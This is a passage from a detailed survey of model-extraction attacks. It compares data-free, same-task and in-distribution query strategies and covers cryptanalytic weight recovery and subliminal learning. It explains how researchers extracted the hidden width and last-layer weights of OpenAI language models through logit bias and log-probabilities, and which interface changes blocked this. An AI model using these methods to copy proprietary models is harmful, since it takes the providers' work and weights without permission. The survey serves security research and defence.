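Several groups have failed to reproduce each other's results. Truong and colleagues re-created MAZE from its description, after its developers declined to share their code, and got 45.6% on CIFAR-10 instead of about 90%. Truong and colleagues reported 88.1% for their own attack, but others got lower results with it. Nguyen and colleagues measured 59.09% after 30 million queries. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, measured 40.61% against one target and 31.18% against another after 20 million queries.

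Differences in input scaling, target training and tuning could explain much of this. Truong and colleagues warn that accuracy can be sensitive to the settings. But an attacker must choose those settings without test images, so the lower figures may be closer to what a real attacker would get. The published accuracies are better read as what the methods can achieve when tuned with real data.

### DiMEx and pretrained image generators

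A new generator produces noise at first, and the attacker uses up queries on those images too. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) calls this the "cold start" problem and avoids it with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a version of the pretrained image generator that the *StolenLoRA* attack also uses. DiMEx leaves the generator unchanged and searches its latent codes, the compact lists of numbers that it turns into images, for those whose images make the target most uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its output probabilities. It then generates a cluster of similar images around each code it finds and trains the substitute on the target's outputs for all of them.

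The table shows how often the substitute agreed with the target when the target returned hard labels. It includes Truong and colleagues' attack and Knockoff Nets.

| Target's dataset | Queries | Knockoff Nets | Truong and colleagues | DiMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2,000 | 45.2% | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| SVHN | 100,000 | 91.2% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 35.4% | 25.1% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 79.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
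| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 59.4% |

At 2,000 queries, DiMEx was ahead of the generator trained from scratch on all five datasets that Thesia and Suthar tested. By 100,000 queries, the generator had overtaken it on three (SVHN, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs). Prior knowledge of images seems to help most when queries are scarce or the task has many classes.

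These numbers should be read with some caution. In the table, Truong and colleagues' attack agrees with the CIFAR-10 target on 85.2% of images after 100,000 hard-label queries. In the original paper, the attack needed 10 million queries and full probabilities to reach 85% accuracy, and its method of estimating gradients does not work with hard labels. The targets in the DiMEx tests started from ImageNet weights, which may have made them easier to copy, but that does not seem enough to explain a hundredfold reduction in queries. It is also unclear how DiMEx's own search works with hard labels, since a single hard label always has zero entropy.

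### Two meanings of "data-free"

Researchers use "data-free" both loosely and in a strict sense, where the attacker uses no real data. Nguyen and colleagues rule out the target's data, statistics about that data and any public dataset. Rosenthal and colleagues call DisGUIDE "completely data-free" to distinguish it from Sanyal and colleagues' method, which can use real photographs as stand-ins.

In the loose sense, "data-free" means only that the attacker lacks the target's training data. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as copying a model without access to its structure, parameters or training data. Sanyal and colleagues label Knockoff Nets as data-free in their comparison tables, although it queries the target only with real photographs.

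Zhu and colleagues' "data-free" attack sends 100,000 ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 target, favouring categories whose names are close in meaning to the target's classes. Much of this data is therefore same-task data, as in one of the Copycat CNN experiments. The copy reached 94.37% accuracy, against 94.97% for the target. The method also adjusts the finished copy on unlabelled images from the target's distribution, although this added only 0.02 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

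DiMEx, like *StolenLoRA*, falls between the two senses. Every query is synthetic, but the queries are useful because the generator was trained on real photographs, just as random words were useful because of pretraining on text. Calling DiMEx data-free is accurate in that the attacker doesn't have to gather real data, but it is misleading about where the information came from.

Comparing DiMEx with a generator that starts from noise mainly measures the value of pretraining. Knockoff Nets is a fairer comparison because it also draws on a large set of public images. At 2,000 queries, DiMEx led Knockoff Nets by 3.7 to 13.3 points and Truong and colleagues' attack by 15.0 to 32.8 points.

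## How much in-distribution data is worth to the attacker

An attacker without suitable data can compensate with millions of queries or with a generator that someone else trained on real photographs, but neither is necessary if the attacker already has the right data. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (revised 2024), Shafran and colleagues measured how much in-distribution data helps and concluded that access to it matters more than the other factors they studied, including the method of choosing queries.

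### The target as a labelling oracle

Papers on model extraction commonly claim or assume that stealing a model saves the attacker from both collecting data and labelling it. Shafran and colleagues find that the attacker often still has to collect data, because existing attacks implicitly rely on being able to sample from the target's data distribution. An attacker who can do that gets only labels from the target. Shafran and colleagues call a target used in this way a labelling oracle.

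The experiments used CIFAR-10 and the entailment task MNLI. The attacker's "prior knowledge" was a share of the target's own training set, such as 1%, 10% or 50%, and the attacker could add data from elsewhere. Added data can help most at 1% and only a little at 50%, where the attacker can already train a good model.

Copies trained on the target's probabilities, its hard labels, or the dataset's true labels performed nearly equally well. If the true labels work as well as the target's answers, the attacker has learned nothing from the target that a human labeller could not have provided.

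The experimental design partly explains this result, because a target's hard labels for its own training images nearly match the true labels. The two sets of labels would differ more on images the target wasn't trained on.

Probabilities did help when the attacker had only 1% of the training set. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists six earlier papers that compared probabilities with hard labels, and all six found that probabilities worked better. In five of them, the attacker had unrelated or synthetic data, and in the sixth, the attacker started from a small seed set. Probabilities seem to help most when the attacker has little in-distribution data.

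In-distribution data also seems to help the attacker less for text. In *Thieves on Sesame Street*, the MNLI copy trained on random words came within ten points of its target's accuracy because it started from BERT, which left little for in-distribution data to add.

### Why the location of the data matters

Shafran and colleagues illustrate their claim with a linear decision boundary, where the queries needed rise from 2 to 6 to 10. A simple count gives the same numbers. Suppose the target sorts points in a plane into two classes, and two well-placed queries are enough to locate one straight piece of the boundary.

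- If the boundary is a single straight line, the attacker needs 2 queries.
- If the boundary bends into three straight pieces, the attacker needs 6 queries to copy all of it.
- If it has five pieces, the attacker needs 10.

Now suppose all real inputs lie around the middle piece. An attacker with real data knows this and needs 2 queries, however often the boundary bends elsewhere. An attacker without real data doesn't know which piece matters and has to locate all five, so 8 of the 10 queries don't improve accuracy on real inputs. The region without real data is vastly larger for images than in this example, because images have thousands of dimensions.

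Shafran and colleagues also tested the idea on a real network, which they altered to give misleading answers to out-of-distribution inputs. An attacker who sends it unrelated images trains the copy on those misleading answers, while an attacker with in-distribution data still gets useful labels.

The experiment shows that attacks with unrelated data depend on the target treating unrelated inputs by roughly the same rules as real ones, and a target need not do this. Ordinary networks do so to a considerable extent, or Knockoff Nets would not have worked. The altered target is therefore good evidence of why those attacks succeed, but it is little evidence of how often they fail against unaltered models.

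Altering a target this way is also hard in practice. The alteration lowered the target's accuracy, and it requires a way to tell the two kinds of input apart. Atli and colleagues' filter did this well for retinal scans but badly for everyday objects. *D-ADD* (2025), a defence for image-labelling services, assumes only that ordinary users' queries resemble the training data more, overall, than attackers' queries do. Even that assumption fails if the attacker has in-distribution data.

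### An exchange rate between kinds of data

Few papers reply directly to the argument, and recent work starts from different premises. Zhao and colleagues describe using data from the same or a similar distribution as the most straightforward way to get a high-fidelity copy. Raj and Varma assume that the attacker has no access to the target's distribution and must query with a substitute. They point to a large body of work on choosing those queries well.

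The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* come closest to an independent test, because they hold the number of queries fixed and vary the data. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.61% accuracy that returned hard labels. The substitute was a ResNet-18 with ImageNet pretraining. The attacker had one of three sources:

- CIFAR-10 itself, the in-distribution data.
- CINIC-10, a larger and harder collection with the same ten classes, as same-task data.
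- Pictures of the same subjects made with Stable Diffusion, as synthetic data.

The table gives the substitute's accuracy with randomly selected queries and with the best of three methods for choosing or altering them.

| Queries | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, best method | CINIC-10, random | CINIC-10, best method | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.31% | 84.51% | 71.32% | 71.58% | 66.06% | 68.30% |
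| 5,000 | 89.11% | 90.22% | 82.19% | 82.96% | 69.44% | 74.34% |
| 10,000 | 92.01% | 93.05% | 84.83% | 85.85% | 73.72% | 78.51% |
| 20,000 | 93.35% | 94.61% | 87.32% | 88.21% | 76.31% | 78.91% |

A thousand random CIFAR-10 images were worth about as much as 5,000 from CINIC-10. Five thousand CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, were worth about as much as 45,000 from CINIC-10, which gave 89.43%. On this task, then, one in-distribution image was worth five to nine same-task images. No number of synthetic images in the experiment matched 1,000 from CIFAR-10; even 45,000 gave only 77.10%.

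Better queries raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.2 points with real images and by 2.2 to 4.9 points with synthetic ones. Switching from CINIC-10 to CIFAR-10 raised it by 6.0 to 11.0 points, and switching from synthetic images to CIFAR-10 raised it by 16.3 to 19.7. These results support the claim that data matters more than query choice, at least for accuracy. If anything, they overstate the benefit of query choice, because the table shows the best of three methods each time. Against the other two targets, some of the methods made copies trained on synthetic data worse, by up to 3.6 points.

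Two features of the test affect the measured value of in-distribution data. The target had trained on the CIFAR-10 images, so it labeled them more accurately than it would have labeled fresh ones. The published CINIC-10 dataset contains CIFAR-10 images as well as shrunken ImageNet photographs. Unless the researchers removed the CIFAR-10 images, the same-task attacker also had some in-distribution data, and the true gap between the two attackers is wider than the measured one.

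The substitutes also became more accurate than their targets. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, this substitute reached 95.29%. A ResNet-34 substitute trained on the answers of a weaker target, with 91.76% accuracy, reached 96.29%. The extra 4.5 points came from the substitute's own data, architecture and pretraining. The attacker could probably have trained an equally good model from true labels, so the high accuracy likely overstates what the attacker gained from the target.

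### When the choice of queries matters more

The best case for query choice comes from experiments with few queries and badly matched data. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, designed an attack for that situation. It needs only hard labels and picks its queries from a public dataset in three steps:

1. It selects the inputs about which the current substitute is least certain, as measured by the entropy −Σₖ qₖ(x) log qₖ(x) of the substitute's probabilities.
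2. It groups those inputs by how the entropy would change with small changes to the input, and takes some from each group so that the queries vary.
3. From what remains, it keeps the inputs closest to earlier queries on which the substitute disagreed most with the target.

The attacker sends the final selection to the target, trains the substitute further and repeats the process. Karmakar and Basu compared this method with random selection and four standard selection methods, using the same number of queries.

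| Target | Source of queries | Queries | Target's accuracy | Marich | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST digits | EMNIST letters | 1,863 | 90.82% | 73.98% | 52.60% |
| Logistic regression, MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 90.82% | 81.06% | 77.93% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | EMNIST letters | 6,317 | 94.83% | 86.83% | 82.51% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 91.82% | 56.11% | 40.66% |
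| BERT, BBC news topics | AG News articles | 1,070 | 98.65% | 87.01% | 76.41% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for three of these rows, but Marich leads whichever figures are used. Its lead ranges from 3 to 21 points, far more than the gain from query choice in *Attackers Can Do Better*.

Both findings can be true. When every available image is in-distribution, nearly any query is useful, so choosing queries carefully adds little. A pool of unrelated images contains many useless queries, so avoiding them helps a lot. Part of this gain probably comes from better-matched data, because careful selection can find the images that most resemble the target's data, as the learned method in Knockoff Nets did.

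Careful selection did not make up for the whole mismatch between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Marich's copy of a CIFAR-10 model reached 56.11% with 8,429 carefully chosen ImageNet photographs. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a small network without pretraining reached 72.28% with 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The gap is large, but the comparison is only rough because the substitutes and targets differ.

The first two rows of the table don't fit a simple rule that more similar data produces a better copy. Handwritten letters look much more like digits than photographs of animals and vehicles do, yet the photographs produced the better copy with half as many queries. The target in those rows is a logistic regression, which applies the same weights to photographs as to digits, and photographs vary more. A linear model's boundary between any two classes is also a single straight piece, so the attacker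 can locate it with inputs from anywhere.

### Saving queries with unlabelled data

Jagielski and colleagues sharply cut the number of queries in a different way. Their attacker has many in-distribution images but queries the target for labels on only a few. The attacker then trains the substitute on both the labelled and unlabelled images, which is called semi-supervised learning. The method they use, MixMatch, trains the substitute partly on its own predicted labels for the unlabelled images.

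The table shows the accuracy of the substitute when the attacker had the target's whole training set without labels. The targets themselves reached 95.75% on CIFAR-10 and 97.36% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |
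| SVHN, labelled images only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries did better than 4,000 queries without it. This is one of the lowest query counts of any attack in the literature, but the attacker also had 50,000 CIFAR-10 images or about 73,000 images of house numbers, all from the target's own training set. The result therefore supports Shafran and colleagues more than it contradicts them, because the attacker needs fewer queries when it has more data. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on data. They describe the target as a labelling oracle, say that extraction by training is hard without natural data, and argue that an attacker would naturally have some data to label.

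Another of their experiments shows that a target's output probabilities can be better training labels than the true ones. The target was an image classifier that Facebook had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, far more than the attacker could obtain. The attacker had 10% of ImageNet, about 130,000 images, and used a semi-supervised method that also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. The substitute reached 64.5% accuracy when trained on the target's probabilities and 62.5% when trained on ImageNet's true labels.

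The two-point gain is real but small next to the target's 84.2% accuracy. The copy trained on 130,000 of the target's answers and missed most of what the target had learned from a billion pictures. A strong target can label images better than the people who labelled ImageNet, but in this test the copy's accuracy was still limited mostly by the attacker's own data.

### What in-distribution data cannot replace

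Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, removed a different advantage, the substitute's pretrained weights. They repeated the Knockoff Nets attack on Caltech-256 and gave the attacker 10,000 images from the target's own dataset. A substitute that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1% accuracy, almost the same as the target's 78.4%, but one with the same data and architecture that started from random weights reached 20.1%.

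Pretraining changed the result by 58 points here, more than the choice of data source did in any of the CIFAR-10 tests. Ten thousand images is only about 39 per class, too few to train a large network from scratch. A large amount of loosely related data can beat a small amount of matching data. In a related test without pretraining, 100,000 ImageNet photographs gave a better copy of a Caltech-256 model than 10,000 of the model's own images did, at 29.7% against 22.4%.

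This limits the claim that in-distribution data matters most. The claim held in experiments where the attacker had enough images, or a pretrained model, to learn general visual features. A pretrained model also gives the attacker the benefit of the data it was trained on, and ImageNet shares many categories with Caltech-256.

Zhang and colleagues also compared data and query choice directly. The target classified Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, and the attacker could make 10,000 queries. A controller, trained by reinforcement learning during the attack, decided how to alter each image before sending it. The attacker started from either random noise or 20 real, unlabelled clothing pictures.

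| | No real images | 20 real images |
|---|---|---|
| Random controller | 44.2% | 72.7% |
| Trained controller | 54.7% | 75.2% |

Twenty real images raised the copy's accuracy by 20.5 points with the trained controller and by 28.5 with the random one. Training the controller added 10.5 points without real images and only 2.5 points with them. Shafran and colleagues described the same pattern two years later. The attacker still made thousands of queries with altered versions of the 20 images, much as in the 2016 attack.

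As in Knockoff Nets, a copy could learn about classes missing from the attacker's data. Zhang and colleagues removed eight of the ten clothing classes from the query set, and the copy still recognised 68.7% of pictures from the missing classes. When they also removed every picture to which the target gave more than a 10% probability of belonging to a missing class, the figure fell to 16.9%. The copy had apparently learned the missing classes mostly from pictures that the target classified as somewhat likely to belong to them.

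### Copying the target's mistakes

The labelling-oracle argument concerns a thief who wants an accurate model, so it leaves out fidelity. The cleverhans blog post *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020) contrasts theft with reconnaissance, where the attacker copies a model to prepare another attack. True labels don't help with reconnaissance because they contain no information about where the target goes wrong, which the attacker can learn only from the target itself.

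*Attackers Can Do Better* reports how often both models were right, which the paper calls joint accuracy. The share of the target's mistakes that the copy repeats is then

$$\frac{\text{fidelity}-\text{joint accuracy}}{1-\text{target's accuracy}}.$$

For the ResNet-18 substitutes with 45,000 queries, the paper's scores give these shares:

| Target | CIFAR-10 queries | CINIC-10 queries | Synthetic queries |
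|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 91.76% accurate | 23% | 43% | 38% |
| ResNet-34 from scratch, 93.61% accurate | 30% | 43% | 37% |
| ResNet-34 with pretraining, 97.14% accurate | 44% | 47% | 36% |

Copies trained on CIFAR-10 queries had the highest overall fidelity, but only because most of the target's answers are correct. Copies trained on CINIC-10 repeated more of each of the three targets' mistakes, and nearly twice as many for the small network. This fits the expectation that a target's answers on its own training images reveal little about its weaknesses.

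Lower accuracy can explain at most part of this result. A less accurate copy makes more errors, and some will match the target's by chance, but the copies trained on synthetic images were the least accurate and still repeated fewer mistakes than those trained on CINIC-10. For an attacker doing reconnaissance, the target's own training images may therefore be less useful than other pictures of the same subjects. Neither this test nor the experiments by Shafran and colleagues shows how fresh in-distribution images would compare.

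### What an attack saves

Shafran and colleagues also put the argument in terms of money. If labelling a dataset costs B dollars and an attack needs n queries, the attack saves labelling costs only when a query costs less than B/n. They use a labelling bill of $2,400. For a data-free attack with 20 million queries,

$$\frac{\$2{,}400}{20{,}000{,}000}=\$0.00012,$$

so each query would have to cost about a hundredth of a cent. For an attack with 3,000 queries, the limit is $0.80. The upper estimate that Rosenthal and colleagues give for 20 million queries, $100,000, is about 40 times the labelling bill.

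The second limit is too generous to the attacker. If 3,000 labels from the target are enough to train a good model, about 3,000 true labels should be enough too, since Shafran and colleagues found that the two work almost equally well. If the $2,400 pays for 50,000 labels, at 4.8 cents each, labelling 3,000 images by hand would cost $144, and the attack would save money only if a query cost less than 4.8 cents. The same applies to semi-supervised extraction, where 250 hand-made labels would cost $12. For everyday photographs, an attacker who has the data gains very little by stealing the labels.

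The first limit is fair only if the attacker could get the data some other way. The $2,400 covers only labels, so an attacker with no images should compare the query bill with the cost of collecting and labelling a dataset, which may be far higher for private data. Oliynyk and colleagues regard the price of a model as an open question and suggest that query fees could provide a lower bound.

Labels are also much more expensive in some fields. If a specialist charged $5 to grade a scan, grading 3,000 scans would cost $15,000, while 3,000 queries at 4.8 cents each would cost $144. A clinic with an archive of ungraded scans could save most of that money by labelling them with a competitor's model. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) gives lower labelling costs as one practical reason to query a model with data from its own distribution.

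However, suitable scans may be hard to get. A reviewer for MICCAI, a medical-imaging conference, objected to an extraction paper that called 5,000 images a limited budget, saying that most medical datasets are smaller than that. Knockoff Nets showed, in its results on retinal scans, that unrelated photographs are a poor substitute for this kind of task. Attackers that already hold patient data, such as medical organisations, therefore probably have the most to gain from free labels in medicine.

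## Recovering weights by calculation, without task data

The attacks described so far train a substitute on the target's answers, so the copy is most reliable on inputs similar to the attacker's queries. An attacker who knows the target's exact mathematical form can sometimes calculate its parameters instead. The copy then matches the target almost everywhere, and it hardly matters whether the queries resembled real data.

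### Solving for a logistic regression

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this for logistic regression, the simple kind of classifier that Amazon's service used for digits in the seed-image attack. With two classes, the model multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant b (the bias) and converts the sum to a probability:

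$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = w\cdot x+b.$$

The attacker chose x and sees p(x), so each answer gives one linear equation in the d weights and the bias. With d + 1 unknowns, d + 1 queries are enough to recover the weights and bias, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a model uses a borrower's standardised income and debt to estimate the chance of repayment. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights, which are 2 for income and −1 for debt, or its bias, which is 0.5.

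| Query (income, debt) | Probability returned | Log of p/(1 − p) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker needed no loan records, and the three queries don't have to describe plausible borrowers. Any three points that don't lie on one line would work in principle.

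The precision of the answers matters more than the realism of the queries. If the interface rounds to two decimals, the same calculation gives weights of 1.95 and −0.98. A query at (100, 0) would be useless, because the probability is so close to 1 that the interface would return exactly 1. If the interface returned only hard labels, the three answers would be "repay", "repay" and "default", which fit infinitely many models.

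Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on two-class models they had trained on public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies chose the same class as the target on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so a larger training set doesn't increase it.

They also copied a small neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters. Its equations are nonlinear, so they used gradient descent to find an approximate solution. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 98.17% of real test data and 94.32% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, agreement rose to 99.96% and 99.99%, respectively. Attacks that used only hard labels needed up to 100 times as many queries.

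In one case, the calculation gave the attacker some of the target's training data. A kernel logistic regression model classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples, so the attacker has to solve for those examples too. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a digit classifier of this kind that stored 20 examples. They started from random guesses and recovered images that resembled individual training digits.

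### Finding where a ReLU network bends

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended exact recovery to deeper networks of ReLU neurons, a common type. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these neurons is piecewise linear, meaning that its output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, where the function bends.

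The attacker searches along a random line through the input space until the slope of the network's output changes, then measures the slope in every input direction on both sides of that point. The other neurons contribute equally on both sides, so the difference comes only from the neuron that switched on or off.

For example, suppose one part of the network computes 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1). When this neuron switches on, the slope rises by 6 along x₁ and falls by 3 along x₂, so its two weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The bend passes through the point (1, 1), where the weighted sum plus the constant must be zero, so if the weights are taken as 2 and −1, the constant is −1. The attacker doesn't need the overall scale, because larger weights in one layer can be offset by smaller ones in the next. The attacker does need a separate test to find which side of the bend the neuron is active on,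 which determines the sign of its weights. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, the same procedure works on the second.

The table shows some of the results. Architectures list the number of inputs, the neurons in each hidden layer and the single output.

| Architecture | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
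| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The largest network was trained on MNIST digits, and copying it took less than an hour. The copy's output was within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the target's over the whole input space. By contrast, the substitutes that Jagielski and colleagues trained on the target's own images often disagreed with it on random noise.

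The attacker needs no pictures of digits, but Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and sees the raw output, and that the target computes with 64-bit precision. The precision is necessary because errors grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover without the refinement step they developed.

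### Progress and limits since 2020

Later work has relaxed most of these assumptions, usually one or two at a time and on very small networks.

Deep networks are harder to extract than early results suggested. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported extracting a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment assumed the attacker already had the absolute values of the weights and needed only their signs. In practice, the earlier methods had rarely got past the third layer, partly because many neurons are inactive at any given bend, which can leave too few independent equations, and partly because bends from deeper layers can look like bends from the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues dealt with both problems and extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons,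 trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They recovered almost all the weights, and the relative error in the output was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space.

The method can now also work when the target returns only hard labels. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used the boundary between two classes, which also bends where a neuron switches on or off. They extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The copies gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attacker still had to know the architecture and be able to send any input.

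*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the architecture, but its attacker sees raw outputs. The attacker guesses the width of a layer and tries to recover the next one. If the guess is three neurons too large, the recovered weights end in exactly three zeros, which reveals the true width.

The 2020 attack also depended on sharp bends, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that a smooth activation function would prevent it. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) instead measures how the output curves. Rounding outputs to four decimals cut its score for recovering weight directions to 0.33, but larger steps between queries brought the score back to 0.92, so rounding alone is a weak defence. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks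 by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers another component of modern language models, but its attack requires querying a block on its own, which a customer of a language model cannot do.

These attacks have not yet worked on large networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the query attacks do not apply to the larger image networks it studies, which compute with 16-bit precision. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network, even with access to the target's gradients and internal activations. The attacks that recovered whole networks needed no task data because their targets were small networks of a known type that computed with high precision, and commercial models rarely meet all three conditions.

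### The last layer of a language model

The last layer of a large language model does have a simple known form. It multiplies the model's hidden state, a list of h numbers computed from the prompt, by a matrix W to produce a score, or logit, for each of the l tokens (words or pieces of words) in the vocabulary. The hidden width h is much smaller than l. In one version of LLaMA, an openly released model, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

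Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the h columns of W. However many prompts the attacker sends, the answers lie in a space of at most h dimensions:

$$Q = W H,\qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q)\le h,$$

where the columns of Q are the answers to different prompts and the columns of H are the hidden states. If h were 2, the answers to two suitable prompts would be enough to build the answer to any other prompt by scaling and adding. In general, the attacker collects answers until new ones stop being independent of the old ones, and the number of independent answers is the hidden width.

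In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. Their prompts were random and did not need to resemble the models' training data, because they only had to produce enough different hidden states.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Last-layer matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
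| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted, estimated at $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | Not attempted, estimated at $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | Not attempted, estimated at $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers did not recover three of the matrices, to keep the weights secure.

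Each recovered matrix matches W only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix G. A model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹g produces the same logits as one with W and g, so an attacker cannot tell them apart from their outputs. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows G down to an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), using the fact that the model's final normalisation step places hidden states on a sphere.

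The attack recovered nothing from the earlier layers, which do most of the computation. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond the last layer, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. The result matters mainly because no earlier attack had stolen precise information about a deployed transformer, the type of network behind these language models.

The attack also depended on OpenAI's interface returning log-probabilities and letting users add a bias to any token's score. The interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so the attack used the bias to raise different tokens into the top five and reveal their scores a few at a time. This is why the attack on ada took millions of queries. Carlini and colleagues suggested removing the bias option, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or not allowing bias and log-probabilities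 in the same query. After the disclosure, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

### Learning from unrelated outputs with shared initial weights

Training can also work with irrelevant inputs if the substitute starts from the target's own initial weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. They call the target the teacher and the substitute the student.

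Their theorem assumes that the two models share initial weights and that the student takes a single small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs. A simplified version, in which the teacher also takes only one step, shows why the inputs need not be relevant. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on some input with respect to the weights. The two models' outputs on that input then differ by about JΔ. A step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

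$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, for any input. The teacher's step reduced the error on the teacher's task, so the student's step should also reduce that error or leave it unchanged. The argument fails if the initial weights differ, because the gap between the outputs then mostly reflects the two random starting points.

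Real training takes many steps, so the theorem does not guarantee the effect in practice. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the original paper's digit experiment 100 times. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three meaningless extra outputs. The teacher learned to classify MNIST digits using only the first ten. The student trained on random-noise images to match only the three extra outputs, and it never saw a digit or a label. It then classified 55.28% of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would score about 10%. Runs ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%.

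The student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, and the effect added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.14%.

In a similar experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*) found that the student's accuracy was 75.16% when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.52% when it did not. Noise images also worked better than real digits as training inputs, the opposite of what happens in ordinary extraction. Li and colleagues think this is because noise activates a wider range of the network's internal features.

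In language models, shared initial weights greatly help a student acquire its teacher's traits, but they are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teacher models a preference for an animal and trained students on number sequences that the teachers wrote. When teacher and student started from the same pretrained model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control model, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

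An attacker rarely knows the random initial weights from which a company trained its model. But if the target began as a public pretrained model, as the BERT classifiers did, the attacker can start from the same weights. Doing so seems to help most when the attacker lacks suitable data. It gave almost no benefit to Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, who already had the target's own training images.

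## Transfer attacks when training data and classes partly overlap

In most research on pure transfer attacks, the substitute and the target train on the same dataset, learn the same classes, and differ only in architecture or random starting weights. This setup makes it easy for the attacker to build a substitute that resembles the target.

Richards and colleagues question the assumption that an attacker who knows nothing about a company's model would have its exact training set. They point out that companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. The attacker may not know the classes either. For example, antivirus products sort malware into families, but each product has its own list of families and definitions, which change constantly.

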